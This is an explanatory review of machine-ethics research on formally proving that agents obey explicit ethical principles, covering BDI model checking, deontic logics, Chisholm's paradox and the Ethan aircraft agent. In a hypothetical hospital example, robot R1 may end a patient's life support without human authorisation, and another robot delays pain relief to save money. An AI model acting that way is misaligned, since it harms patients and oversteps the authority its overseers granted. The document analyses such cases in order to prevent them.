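# Can Explicit Ethical Principles in an Agent's Architecture Guarantee That It Obeys Them?

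## What would it mean to prove that an agent obeys an ethical principle?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how to make artificial agents behave in ethically acceptable ways. In this literature, an agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and decides for itself what to do. Some designers write ethical principles into the agent as rules, rankings or numerical values, which it uses whenever it chooses an action. Because people can read these principles and follow how the agent applies them, researchers have hoped to go beyond testing and give a formal guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that the agent obeys its principles whenever certain listed assumptions hold.

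A simple example shows what such a proof would have to establish. A care robot in an elderly patient's flat holds a copy of her medical records and has one ethical instruction, never to disclose them. A visitor asks the robot which drugs the patient takes.

### One pass through a cognitive architecture

What happens next depends partly on the robot's cognitive architecture, which is the fixed design of its memories, its reasoning steps and the cycle that links perception to action. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes the parts shared by two of the best-known architectures. Working memory holds the current situation and the agent's goals. Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to act, usually as rules that specify conditions to test against working memory and changes to make when those conditions hold. Declarative memory stores facts and experiences long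 term, and separate modules handle perception and movement.

Soar, an architecture intended for general-purpose AI agents, runs these parts in a repeating decision cycle, which *NL2GenSym* (2025) divides into five phases. In the care robot, the input phase would put the visitor's question into working memory. Rules whose conditions match then propose operators (Soar's term for candidate actions), which here are to read out the list, refuse, or ask the patient. Soar compares preferences to select one. Further rules apply it by changing working memory, and the output phase sends a command to the loudspeaker. If the preferences don't determine a choice, Soar registers an impasse and opens a substate, a smaller problem in which the same cycle works out what to select.

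Laird notes that learning can add new rules and facts to the memories but cannot change the modules or the connections between them. A proof about such an agent can rely on the modules and connections staying fixed, but it must account for the rules and facts the agent may learn. Hajdas (2025), in *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, reviewed nine working ethical agents of this type, each built on a different architecture, and judged the approach ready only for small-scale experiments. For at least four of the nine, the developers described no formal validation.

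### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A designer could build the instruction about the records into the robot in two ways. One is to leave the loudspeaker unconnected to the records, so that the robot cannot read them aloud. The other is to store the rule itself and have the robot consult it. The philosopher James Moor made this distinction in a 2006 classification, and *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) restates the classification with examples.

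An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, typically for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount without representing any rule about honesty. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about many situations, and can work out what to do when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, they act from ethics, not merely according to it. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the main example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor recommends that robot ethics aim for explicit agents, but concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree.

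Moor wanted to establish a robot's competence in some area inductively, by comparing its decisions with human judgements or by asking it for justifications and assessing them. This is a much less demanding standard than the proof a formal guarantee requires.

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that implicit agents are not enough, because designers cannot foresee enough of the situations their agents will face. For example, a warehouse robot stops abruptly because its obstacle avoidance has detected a worker close by. The worker, who was about to dash past, runs into the robot and is injured because of the built-in precaution.

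Scheutz then tries to repair a simple decision rule, "in situation S do A", one step at a time. If the designer blocks A wherever it is impermissible, the robot may stand idle where idleness does harm. If the designer also forbids inaction and has the robot take the best permissible action, the robot has nothing to choose from when every action is impermissible. It could then take the action with the highest utility, a numerical score for how good the results are, but nothing ensures that the scores reflect how serious each wrong is. His main example is close to the care robot. A patient in severe pain asks for a painkiller that would do no harm, but the robot has a duty to consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication, and the connection is down. He argues that people get through such cases by reasoning with explicit obligations, norms and values, and that robots will need to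 do something similar.

Scheutz and the psychologist Bertram Malle have also called for explicit mechanisms for moral competence in robot architectures generally. Scheutz returned to the subject in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017), which, according to Hajdas's summary, suggests cognitive architectures as a way to build ethics into artificial agents. In the earlier chapter, at least, he claims that explicit norms would lead to less harm, not that they would guarantee good conduct. He also lists detecting that a situation is morally charged among the problems still to be solved.

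Explicit agents also provide less assurance than implicit ones. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), prefer implicit agents wherever they are adequate, because developers can examine the moral choices during construction and say in advance how the machine will act. Where the surroundings are too complex or unpredictable for that, they see no alternative to explicit agents. This is a problem for anyone who wants a proof, because the settings that call for explicit principles are also the hardest to describe in advance.

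Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, call an agent explicitly ethical only if some theory of which actions are ethical partly predicts its behaviour and nobody can guarantee that it will always choose one of those actions. On this definition, an agent with a proof of obedience is implicit, whatever rules it contains. On their view, the most anyone can guarantee about an explicit agent is that it will always take certain considerations into account.

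The two 2018 papers share an author, Slavkovik, but classify the same machines differently. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues cite Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a component that vetoes unlawful uses of force by a military robot, as an example of implicit agency, while Dennis and Slavkovik survey it among the explicitly ethical systems. Under the stricter definition, explicit agents cannot have guarantees, but only because the definition rules them out, and adopting it changes no machine's behavior. Moor's test, whether the agent represents ethical rules and reasons with them, leaves open whether explicit agents can have guarantees. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also have a reason to doubt such guarantees that does not depend on the definition. The norms people care about most are vague and depend on context, so something has to interpret them, and an agent that does so may do it badly.

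### Writing the principle as a formula

The method that verifiers of ethical agents use most often, according to Dennis and Slavkovik, comes from Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*. It starts from a BDI agent, one that a programmer writes in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's stored information, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These words refer to entries in data structures and imply nothing about an inner life. The programmer also supplies plans, each with a goal, some conditions on beliefs, and a list of steps. For the care robot one plan might read:

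    Goal(answer(x)) : Belief(asks_for_records(x)), Belief(authorised(x))
        <- Action(fetch_record), Action(tell(x))

Under one plan, if the robot has the goal of answering person x and believes that x wants a record and has authority to see it, the robot fetches the record and tells x what it contains. Under a second plan, the robot would refuse people without authority. The program repeatedly adds beliefs from perception, processes messages, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out the next step. Because the beliefs and goals are explicit, a verifier can check why the agent chose an action as well as which action it chose.

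Ethical instructions classify acts as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. An act is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Deontic logic provides symbols for these notions, along with axioms that matter when the agent itself reasons in the logic. A verifier who examines the agent from outside often needs only temporal logic, which describes what is true at different moments in a run. Its two main operators are "always" (□) and "eventually" (◊). □φ means that φ holds now and at every later moment, and ◊φ means that φ holds now or at some later moment.

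A prohibition usually becomes an "always" formula. With A for "the agent performs the action" and B for "the agent believes", the robot's instruction might become

□(A tell(x) → B authorised(x))

or, in words, at every moment, if the robot is telling x the records, it believes that x has authority to see them. A duty to act tends to need "eventually" as well: □(A refuse(x) → ◊A notify_nurse) requires the robot to notify a nurse at some point after each refusal. It sets no deadline, so a robot that waits ten years complies. A formula of this kind is a specification, the precise statement of the property that the verifier sets out to prove.

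### Deduction, model checking and testing

There are two main ways to prove that a system meets its specification φ. One is theorem proving, in which the verifier writes a logical description of the system, ψ, and derives φ from it by rules of inference, with a computer finding or checking the steps. The result is a theorem, ⊢ ψ → φ, which means that any system fitting the description has the property φ. For the care robot, ψ might include the premises that only one plan contains the action tell(x) and that the robot adopts that plan only when it believes that x is authorised. It follows that whenever the robot tells x the records, it believes that x is authorised.

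That argument is invalid because the plan has two steps, and a message withdrawing x's authority could arrive after the robot has fetched the record but before it speaks. The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that the belief persists until the robot finishes the plan, and that premise is false for this program.

Model checking finds the same fault by search. The verifier takes a model M that defines all the system's possible runs, and an algorithm searches them for a violation. If there is none, M ⊨ φ, meaning that the model satisfies the formula. Fisher, Dennis and Webster search the agent program itself, so they don't have to write a simplified copy. Their tool runs the program on a modified Java virtual machine, supplies incoming perceptions at random, and explores both branches of each random choice. When it finds a violation, it returns the offending run as a counterexample.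 In this example, a nurse would ask for the records, a message would end her authority, and the robot would read them out anyway. The programmer could then add a second check just before the robot speaks.

The search is feasible because a decision-making agent mostly works with yes-or-no facts, such as whether a reading has crossed a threshold, rather than exact sensor values. The search is still large, since two yes-or-no perceptions give four combinations per cycle, and ten cycles give 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of input. Model checkers reduce the work by not re-exploring states they have already visited.

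Testing covers only some of the possible runs. A tester who never thinks of withdrawing someone's authority in mid-conversation will miss the fault, however many other conversations the robot passes. But a test on the physical robot includes the microphones, the motors and the people in the room, most of which a model leaves out. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore use formal verification for the agent's choices, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control systems beneath it, and tests in real environments for the hardware.

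### The form of a guarantee and its four steps

Whichever method produces it, a formal guarantee has the same general form:

If the assumptions Γ hold, then every run of program P in model M satisfies formula φ.

Changing any one of the four terms changes what the proof establishes. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the example of a robot searching rubble for survivors. With no assumptions about its sensors, they can prove that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If they assume that the sensors detect people accurately and that the motor control works, they can prove that the robot will find the human or the area really is empty, but this stronger conclusion is guaranteed only if those assumptions are true.

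A guarantee that the care robot obeys the principle "never disclose the records" must establish that the records will stay private. Getting from the wording of the principle to that outcome takes four steps, and a proof can succeed at one step while another fails.

The first goes from principle to formula. The specification above has to mean what the patient and her doctors mean, including who counts as authorised and whether a hint counts as telling. Small differences in the logic matter too. The formula □(B ¬authorised(x) → ¬A tell(x)) is easy to mistake for a restatement of the specification, but it forbids telling x only when the robot believes that x lacks authority. A robot with no belief either way about a stranger could read out the whole file without violating it. A theorem prover cannot determine which version people wanted. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, separates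 the ethical encoding (the formal rules or utilities that represent the principles) from the mechanism that applies it, and leaves approval of the encoding, in theory, to stakeholders.

Theorem proving and model checking are used mostly in the next step, from formula to decision. Dennis describes an ethical reasoner as a function that takes a situation, an ethical encoding and a set of available actions, and returns the actions it recommends or allows. Once people have accepted the encoding, the remaining task is broadly to prove that the function always picks the least bad option by the encoding's own standard. Dennis would add sanity checks, for instance that no ethical calculation overrides a basic safety or legal limit, and trials of particular scenarios to see whether the function chooses what people think it should.

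The decision then has to become the corresponding action. The agent selects "refuse" and hands the command to other software. If the speech system still has an earlier reply in its queue, the visitor hears the list of drugs even though every decision was correct. A proof about the agent program does not rule this out unless Γ includes the assumption that commands take effect as intended, and someone has to establish that assumption separately.

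The last step is from action to outcome, and it can go wrong even when the robot obeys the formula. The robot may correctly read the patient her own dosage while the visitor listens behind the door. Or a stranger in a nurse's uniform may deceive the robot about who he is, and it tells him everything. The formula holds throughout that conversation, because the robot believed he was authorised. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues more generally that the ability to solve a well-formalised ethical problem is necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour, since ethical reasoning systems take for granted facts such as whether a soldier is surrendering. Fisher, Dennis and Webster openly accept this limit. Because no model of the real world is exact, they verify that the agent never chooses what it believes will lead to something bad, and they make no promise about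 effects. They defend this by comparing the agent with people, whom we regard as acting safely if they have weighed the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see.

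## Can an agent be restricted to actions it can prove are permitted?

Verifiers usually prove properties of an agent before it is switched on. Another approach gives the agent its own theorem prover and lets it take only those actions it can prove are permitted. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes this for robots in hospitals and on battlefields. People would choose an ethical code and write it in a deontic logic, which the robots would use for their proofs. A care robot built this way would need no rule against telling a visitor which drugs a patient takes, because it would stay silent unless it could prove that telling them was permitted.

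The proposal aims to meet two conditions: robots take only permissible actions, and they perform every action that is obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions. Without the second condition, a robot that did nothing would usually pass. The exception for conflicts is large, though, because it covers Scheutz's hard cases, in which every available action breaks some rule. The two conditions don't specify what the robot should do in those cases.

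### Three sets of formulas

The robot would reason from three sets of formulas, all in the same logic. The first is the ethical code, which for a hospital would classify medical procedures as permitted, forbidden or obligatory in given circumstances. The second describes the domain, including details such as the floor plan of the building. The third is a general ontology of time, events, actions and agents, with no ethical content. It would state, for example, that the relation "later than" is transitive.

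Bringsjord and colleagues do not choose between ethical theories. A hospital could calculate painkiller doses by utilitarian reasoning and still treat mercy killing as a matter of strict duty. The researchers insist on proofs that people can follow, so they favour natural deduction. In this method, a reasoner supposes something, derives consequences and then discharges the supposition, much as mathematicians do. Many automatic provers use resolution instead, and few people outside the field can read its output.

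They favor logic partly because ethicists already state their theories as declarative sentences and argue from them, and partly because of logic's record in computer science. Their main reason is trust, since a robot that passes every trial can still fail the next one. A proof avoids that problem, but it helps less with a hospital robot than with a sorting algorithm, because the robot reasons from a patient's chart and a floor plan, which come from observation, and any errors in them carry over into its conclusions.

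### Standard deontic logic

The philosopher G. H. von Wright launched deontic logic as a branch of symbolic logic in 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, by analogy with the logic of necessity and possibility. The version that became standard adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic. ○P means that it ought to be the case that P. There are two rules of inference and three axiom schemas:

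- From a proof of P, infer ○P.
- From P and P → Q, infer Q.
- A1: all tautologies.
- A2: ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q).
- A3: ○P → ¬○¬P.

The first rule applies only when P is a theorem, provable without any assumptions about the world, so it does not turn facts into duties. Under A2, if "if P then Q" is obligatory and P is obligatory, then Q is obligatory too. Under A3, P and not-P cannot both be obligatory. Since P is permitted when ¬○¬P holds, A3 also means that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

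*Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) gives the usual interpretation in terms of possible worlds. The worlds "reachable" from the actual world are those in which everyone meets every obligation. ○P is true if P holds in all reachable worlds. A3 amounts to requiring that at least one such world exists.

This logic has no place for an agent. The formula ○(the patient gets her painkiller) does not settle whether a robot or the night nurse should bring it. It won't do simply to put the agent inside the formula, as in "it ought to be the case that the robot gives the drug". It might be best of all if a robot gave an untested drug and the patient recovered, yet few people would conclude that the robot ought to give it. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore turned to a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which Yuko Murakami had axiomatised. It has two operators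 for an agent a:

    Δ[a] P    a sees to it that P
    ⊖[a] P    a ought to see to it that P

### The intensive care example

Their worked example is set in an imagined hospital in 2020, where two robots look after two patients overnight. Robot R1 cares for H1, who is on life support and whom the staff expect to wean off it as she regains strength. Robot R2 cares for H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very costly drug controls. Each robot can do one bad thing. R1 can perform *term*, ending H1's life support without human authorisation so that five people waiting for organs can have hers. R2 can perform *delay*, withholding the painkiller for a time to save the hospital money.

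There are four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* extends it to R2. O, which is closer to common sense, governs R2, and O* extends it to R1.

    J  → ⊖[R1] term
    O  → ⊖[R2] ¬delay
    J* → J      and    J* → ⊖[R2] delay
    O* → O      and    O* → ⊖[R1] ¬term

Four more formulas link what the robots do to how good the outcome is. Bringsjord and colleagues grade the outcomes with symbols instead of numbers so that readers don't think they are adding up utilities.

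| | R2 gives the painkiller | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | +!! (best) | − (bad) |
| R1 ends life support | −! (very bad) | −!! (worst) |

The prover then receives one query for each code: does the best outcome, +!!, follow from it? Under J the answer is no, since R1 ends life support and only the two lower outcomes remain. J* adds the delay and leads to the worst outcome. Under O, R2 must deliver the drug, but nothing stops R1 from ending life support, so +!! is possible without being provable. Only O* succeeds:

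1. O* implies O, so R2 ought to see to it that there is no delay.
2. O* also implies that R1 ought to see to it that there is no termination.
3. Both robots do what they ought to do.
4. So R1 keeps life support on, R2 gives the drug, and +!! follows.

The overseers, having tried all four codes, would install O*.

### Where the obedience comes from

Step 3 does not follow from any of the codes. Bringsjord and colleagues add it as what they call a natural and key assumption, that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations:

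    ⊖[a] (⊖[a] P) → Δ[a] P

If a robot has a stringent obligation, meaning that it ought to see to it that it ought to see to P, then it does see to P. The codes create only plain obligations, so the proofs also need the premise that these obligations are stringent. The researchers write that the proofs are easy once someone grants that premise, and they leave the stringency to human overseers working with an interactive prover.

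The example therefore shows what follows if the robots obey O*, which helps the hospital choose a code. But whether R1 obeys depends on its program. No axiom about obligation can settle that, because having an obligation does not logically imply fulfilling it.

Furbach and colleagues re-ran the example in a way that makes this easier to see. They translated it into standard deontic logic and checked whether the formulas are consistent with O* being in force while some ideal world lacks the best outcome. They are not, so under O* the best outcome holds in every ideal world. This proof doesn't assume that the robots obey, so its conclusion is weaker. It would still be true if R1 ignored its code and switched off the ventilator, because it concerns only worlds where the robots behave. In a shorter version of this work, *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015)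 timed the query at 2.596 seconds with their prover Hyper and 2.548 seconds with another reasoner, Pellet.

To get obedience, an engineer would have to write a program that sends each proposed action to the prover and passes the command to the motors only if the prover returns a proof. Someone would then have to show that no other route to the motors exists. The intensive care proofs do not cover such a program. Bringsjord and colleagues implemented the logic and ran the proofs, but the robots and the ward were fictional.

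### When someone has already done wrong

Even a robot that always obeys its principles will work with people who sometimes break theirs. Bringsjord and colleagues raise this problem with their own method, using a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. In their hospital version, a surgeon, Jones, fails to operate. Let s stand for "Jones performs the surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient he is going to perform the surgery".

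1. ○s: Jones ought to operate.
2. ○(s → t): it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → ○¬t: if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell her that he will.
4. ¬s: he doesn't operate.

This situation is ordinary and has probably happened. But line 2 and A2 give ○s → ○t, which with line 1 gives ○t. Lines 3 and 4 give ○¬t. By A3, ○t implies ¬○¬t, which contradicts ○¬t.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including that any given action is permitted. So if a human's neglect of a duty led to a contradiction, a robot restricted to actions it can prove are permitted would have no restrictions.

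Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, produced this failure on a computer, using an example from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them. A separate agreement obliges it to keep data that it has processed lawfully. They then added the fact that the company had processed a man's data unlawfully. Given these sentences in standard deontic logic, a theorem prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. When they asked whether there was also an obligation to kill Mary, who had no part in the case, the prover proved that there was.

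Rewording the rules removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. Furbach and colleagues compare three formalisations of a similar case, in which a man ought not to steal, steals, and ought to be punished if he steals. One is inconsistent. Another is consistent, but its punishment rule, ○(steals → punished), follows from the ban on stealing alone, as would ○(steals → rewarded). The version they prefer is consistent and keeps the punishment rule informative, but its remaining rule, that he ought not to be punished if he doesn't steal, follows trivially from the fact that he stole.

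Dyadic deontic logics change the operator instead. In the philosopher Lennart Åqvist's system E, ○(t/s) means that t is obligatory given s. Worlds are ranked from better to worse, and ○(t/s) is true if t holds in all the best worlds where s holds. For Jones, the best worlds are those where he operates and tells the patient. Among the worlds where he doesn't operate, the best are those where he keeps quiet. All four sentences can be true together, because the duty to keep quiet concerns only the second group. Benzmüller and colleagues re-ran the data protection case in system E. A model finder produced a situation in which all the rules and facts held, which proves them consistent, and the obligation to kill Mary no longer followed.

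An agent using system E must include the missed operation as a condition when it asks what Jones ought to do. Without that condition, the system still implies that he ought to tell the patient, because he does so in the best worlds overall. A logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones has separate operators for what ought ideally to happen and what ought to happen now that things have gone wrong.

Other logicians use explicit lists of norms instead of rankings of worlds. In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, b), meaning "if a then b", and the logic determines which obligations follow from particular facts. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) handles both exceptions and violations. Its example is a rule against having a fence around your house. If you own a dog, an obligation to have a fence overrides the rule. If you simply break the rule, a secondary obligation requires the fence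 to be white. The two cases have different derivations, which a robot would need in order to tell an exception from a violation.

### Running out of time

Reasoning is generally slower in logics that can express more. The logic of the intensive care example is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. But it cannot express even Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being, which requires a formula about every robot, every human and every state of affairs that would injure the human. In logics that allow such general formulas, a prover may search forever when no proof exists.

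Bringsjord and colleagues were not very worried about speed. They guessed that the three sets would together contain no more than about four million formulas, and cited work showing that computers could already reason quickly enough over sets that large. Their group's later experiments with a richer logic took around a second, but used fewer than forty formulas.

When a robot has limited time to prove that an action is permitted, there are three possible results. The prover may find a proof. It may find a countermodel, a situation in which all the formulas are true but the action is not permitted, which shows that no proof exists. Or it may run out of time. If the automated techniques give no verdict, Bringsjord and colleagues want the robot to suspend its behaviour and consult people, who work on the question with the help of the interactive prover.

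Suspending action can cause harm. Suppose R2 can't establish whether it may give H2 the painkiller and stops to wait for the overseers. This delays her medication, which O* forbids. If waiting doesn't count as an action, the robot still meets the condition that it take only provably permissible actions, but it fails the condition that it do what is obligatory. In Scheutz's example, the robot can't consult anyone either, because the link to its supervisor is down. A code could specify which way to err for each kind of decision, but people would have to write those defaults in advance.

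Bringsjord and colleagues also concede that their method cannot help where people are unable to formulate an ethical code. They advise against putting robots in life-or-death situations of that kind.

### Beliefs, intentions and double effect

Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute later built a much more expressive logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. It has operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do at a given time. It is built on the event calculus, an established set of axioms for how events change facts. The developers say that the new logic's obligation operator, which expresses what an agent ought to do under a given condition, prevents the standard contradictions of deontic logic.

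A theorem prover that treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate can derive contradictions. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives the example of a detective who knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but doesn't know that Moe, who owns the knife, is the killer. Such a prover will replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the premise. The paper's program, ShadowProver, avoids this by temporarily replacing each statement about knowledge, belief or obligation with a single opaque symbol. It passes the result to an ordinary first-order prover, and if that fails, it applies the special rules for knowledge, belief and obligation and tries again.

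They used it to automate the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about acts with both good and bad results. In their version, an act complies if:

- it is not forbidden in itself;
- its net benefit exceeds some threshold;
- the agent intends a good effect and no bad one;
- the bad effects are not the means to the good ones.

A further clause, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, proved too hard to automate and they left it out.

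To decide whether a harm was a means to the good effect, the test removes from the axioms every formula that mentions the things involved in the harm. If the good effect then fails to come about, the harm was a means to it. They tried this on two cases in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. The trolley still changes track when that person is removed from the axioms, so his death was a side effect. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing someone in front of it. Without him the trolley doesn't stop, so his death was a means. The program accepted the switch and rejected the push. Each simulation used 38 or 39 formulas and took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds. Checking three of the conditions in both cases added 0.57 seconds, and the means test added 0.49 seconds for the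 switch and 0.055 for the push.

This approach also assumes obedience, but in a different form. A rule of the calculus lets the prover conclude that an agent intends to do something if the agent is obligated to do it, believes it is obligated, and knows it is in the relevant situation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the obligation to save the two people into the axioms by hand and derived the intention from it. Whether a real robot forms that intention again depends on its program.

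The double-effect test also reverses the 2006 proposal's requirement that the robot have a proof that an action is permitted. Its first condition holds if there is *no* proof that the action is forbidden (the printed formula has an extra negation sign, which looks like a slip), and its condition on bad intentions likewise depends on the absence of a proof. If the code omits a rule, a robot of the 2006 kind will tend to stand still, while one using the double-effect test may go ahead.

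This makes the reliability of a failed search important. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe an algorithm that returns "fail" when it can derive nothing new. They leave proving that it is sound (it never accepts a false proof) and complete (it never misses a real one) to future work. An independent program could check any proof the prover returns. But a "fail" comes with no proof to check, and an incomplete prover could return "fail" even when a prohibition follows from the code.

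*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* has a diagram that places a stack of ethical reasoning layers, one of them built on the calculus, on a small humanoid robot called Nao. The group's laboratory owns several of these robots, but the diagram does not show that the design was tested on one. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) propose four steps: choose an ethical theory, automate the proofs, build the reasoning into the robot's operating system, and install that system in a physical machine.

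Their own demonstration in that paper is a simulated military scenario in which a squad must decide whether to destroy a former hospital that terrorists may be using and that may also contain civilians. Two drones and a wall-penetrating radar report on who is inside, but one drone is faulty at first, so the reports conflict. An "adjudicator" program weighs them and gives people a recommendation based on double effect. Other things being equal, it rates a claim as more reasonable the more agents believe it. That may be a sensible way to handle conflicting sensors, but it means the proof can depend on a premise that was accepted because more agents believed it.

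### LogiKEy and the newest work

Unlike the Rensselaer group, Benzmüller and colleagues designed their framework, LogiKEy, to make it easy to swap one deontic logic for another, because they doubt that anyone will soon agree on the right one. The designer defines the operators of a chosen logic inside higher-order logic, a very expressive language for which good provers already exist. For example, "possibly P" at a world w becomes "there is a world v reachable from w where P holds". Defining system E this way takes about thirty lines of code. A faithfulness theorem, proved on paper, guarantees that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

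LogiKEy has three layers: logics, ethical or legal theories written in them, and applications. The data protection case belongs to the middle layer, as does a computer-checked version of Alan Gewirth's argument that every purposive agent has a right to freedom and well-being. All of this has run in proof assistants, mainly Isabelle/HOL. Benzmüller and colleagues leave the use of LogiKEy in cars, smart homes and social robots to future research. They also report a failure relevant to the 2006 proposal. A student embedded a temporal logic from the "sees to it that" family, which includes Horty's, but the model finders gave no answers because the logic requires infinite models and the tools search only finite ones. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023) continues the work with conditional obligations, which are still defined by the best worlds.

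*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) is about how obligations change as agents act. It uses the situation calculus, a logic for representing how actions change facts. Regression is a technique for rewriting a question about what holds after a series of actions, one action at a time, into a question about the starting situation. The paper extends this technique, and the theorem that justifies it, to obligations. A care robot could use it to work out whether it may still read out a record after a message has withdrawn the nurse's authority. The result is a theorem about the formalism, so an engineer would still have to build it into an agent.

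In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) combined LogiKEy's logics with two large language models from 2024, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1. They wrote 103 test cases, 47 of them typical of bioethics. In one, a patient whose fever has left her severely confused refuses a simple life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that the doctor ought to treat her. The language model translates the premises, the conclusion and an explanation into formulas, and Isabelle/HOL tries to derive the conclusion. If it can't, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

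The best combination was GPT-4o with the logic KD, which reached a valid explanation in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%). KD is another name for standard deontic logic, which cannot handle the case of Jones and the surgery. The dyadic logics that can handle such cases did worse, and the models made more syntax errors when writing in them. Success in this experiment means that the formal explanation supports the formal conclusion. The language model wrote both, and it could change the explanation until the proof succeeded. Farjami and colleagues were testing explanations of ethical judgements, and their experiment did not include an agent that waited for the prover's result before acting.

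## What has been proved about agents that choose plans by ethical rules?

A robot that acts only when it can prove an action is permitted cannot act when every available action breaks a rule. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their collaborators have designed agents that compare the options in that situation and take the least bad one. These agents don't need a theorem prover while they run, because their designers use model checking to prove properties of the program in advance.

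### Running a program through every combination of beliefs

The designers use a model checker called AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes it as one half of a framework named MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages). The other half is a toolkit for writing interpreters for BDI languages in Java, and AJPF can check programs in any language with such an interpreter. The framework is public and includes code for the aircraft, robot and smart-home agents described here, so other people can rerun the proofs.

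The checker AJPF works here as it did in the search for the fault in the care robot's program. It gives the agent one combination of incoming beliefs and lets the agent run through its reasoning cycle until it finishes or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined. AJPF then returns to the last point where the agent received information and supplies a different combination, repeating this until it has tried them all. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues call this a kind of exhaustive testing.

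The checker does not require a theory of how the world behaves. It gives the agent both true and false beliefs, including combinations that could never occur. A successful proof therefore covers the agent's choice under every possible sensor error. However, this makes the search larger and sometimes produces a counterexample that is physically impossible.

### Ethan: an aircraft with a ranked list of concerns

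Ethan is a BDI language for agents that control unmanned aircraft. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues first described it, as a prototype, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013). Ethical reasoning in Ethan is a fallback. The agent's ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, the traffic code for pilots, and the designers assume that those plans are ethical. If no plan applies, or the one the agent has tried isn't working, the agent requests new plans from an external planner. The planner lists the ethical concerns that each new plan risks violating.

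To choose among these plans, the agent consults an ethical policy, a finite set of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate them, with ties allowed. A principle E_φ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow not-φ. The policy also includes an empty principle that nothing can violate, ranked below all the others, so that any violation is worse than none. In the designers' example, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

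General principles like these must be translated into concrete concerns for each context. For example, moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but nobody when it is in the air. Ethan's contexts are phases of flight, such as taxiing or landing, and each phase has its own ranked list of concerns. All the concerns on a list apply at once, unlike the secondary duties in Chisholm's puzzle, which arise only after someone has neglected a primary duty.

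In Dennis's summary, plan P1 is worse than plan P2 in any of three cases:

- P1 violates a concern and P2 violates none.
- Leaving aside the concerns that both violate, the worst one that P1 violates is more serious than the worst one that P2 violates.
- Those worst concerns are equally serious, but P1 violates more concerns.

In the main example, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the right-hand side. The planner returns three plans, and the concerns they raise are ranked from 1 (least serious) to 4.

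| Plan | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | own aircraft (1), people (3) |
| Continue | manned aircraft (4) |

Turning left and turning right both risk damage to the agent's own aircraft, so that concern doesn't affect the choice between them. Turning left also risks damaging hardware, but turning right risks harming people, which is worse. Continuing violates only one concern, but that concern is more serious than either of those violated by turning left, so the aircraft turns left. The test ignores how likely or severe a violation is, so a remote chance of hitting the manned aircraft would count the same as a certain collision.

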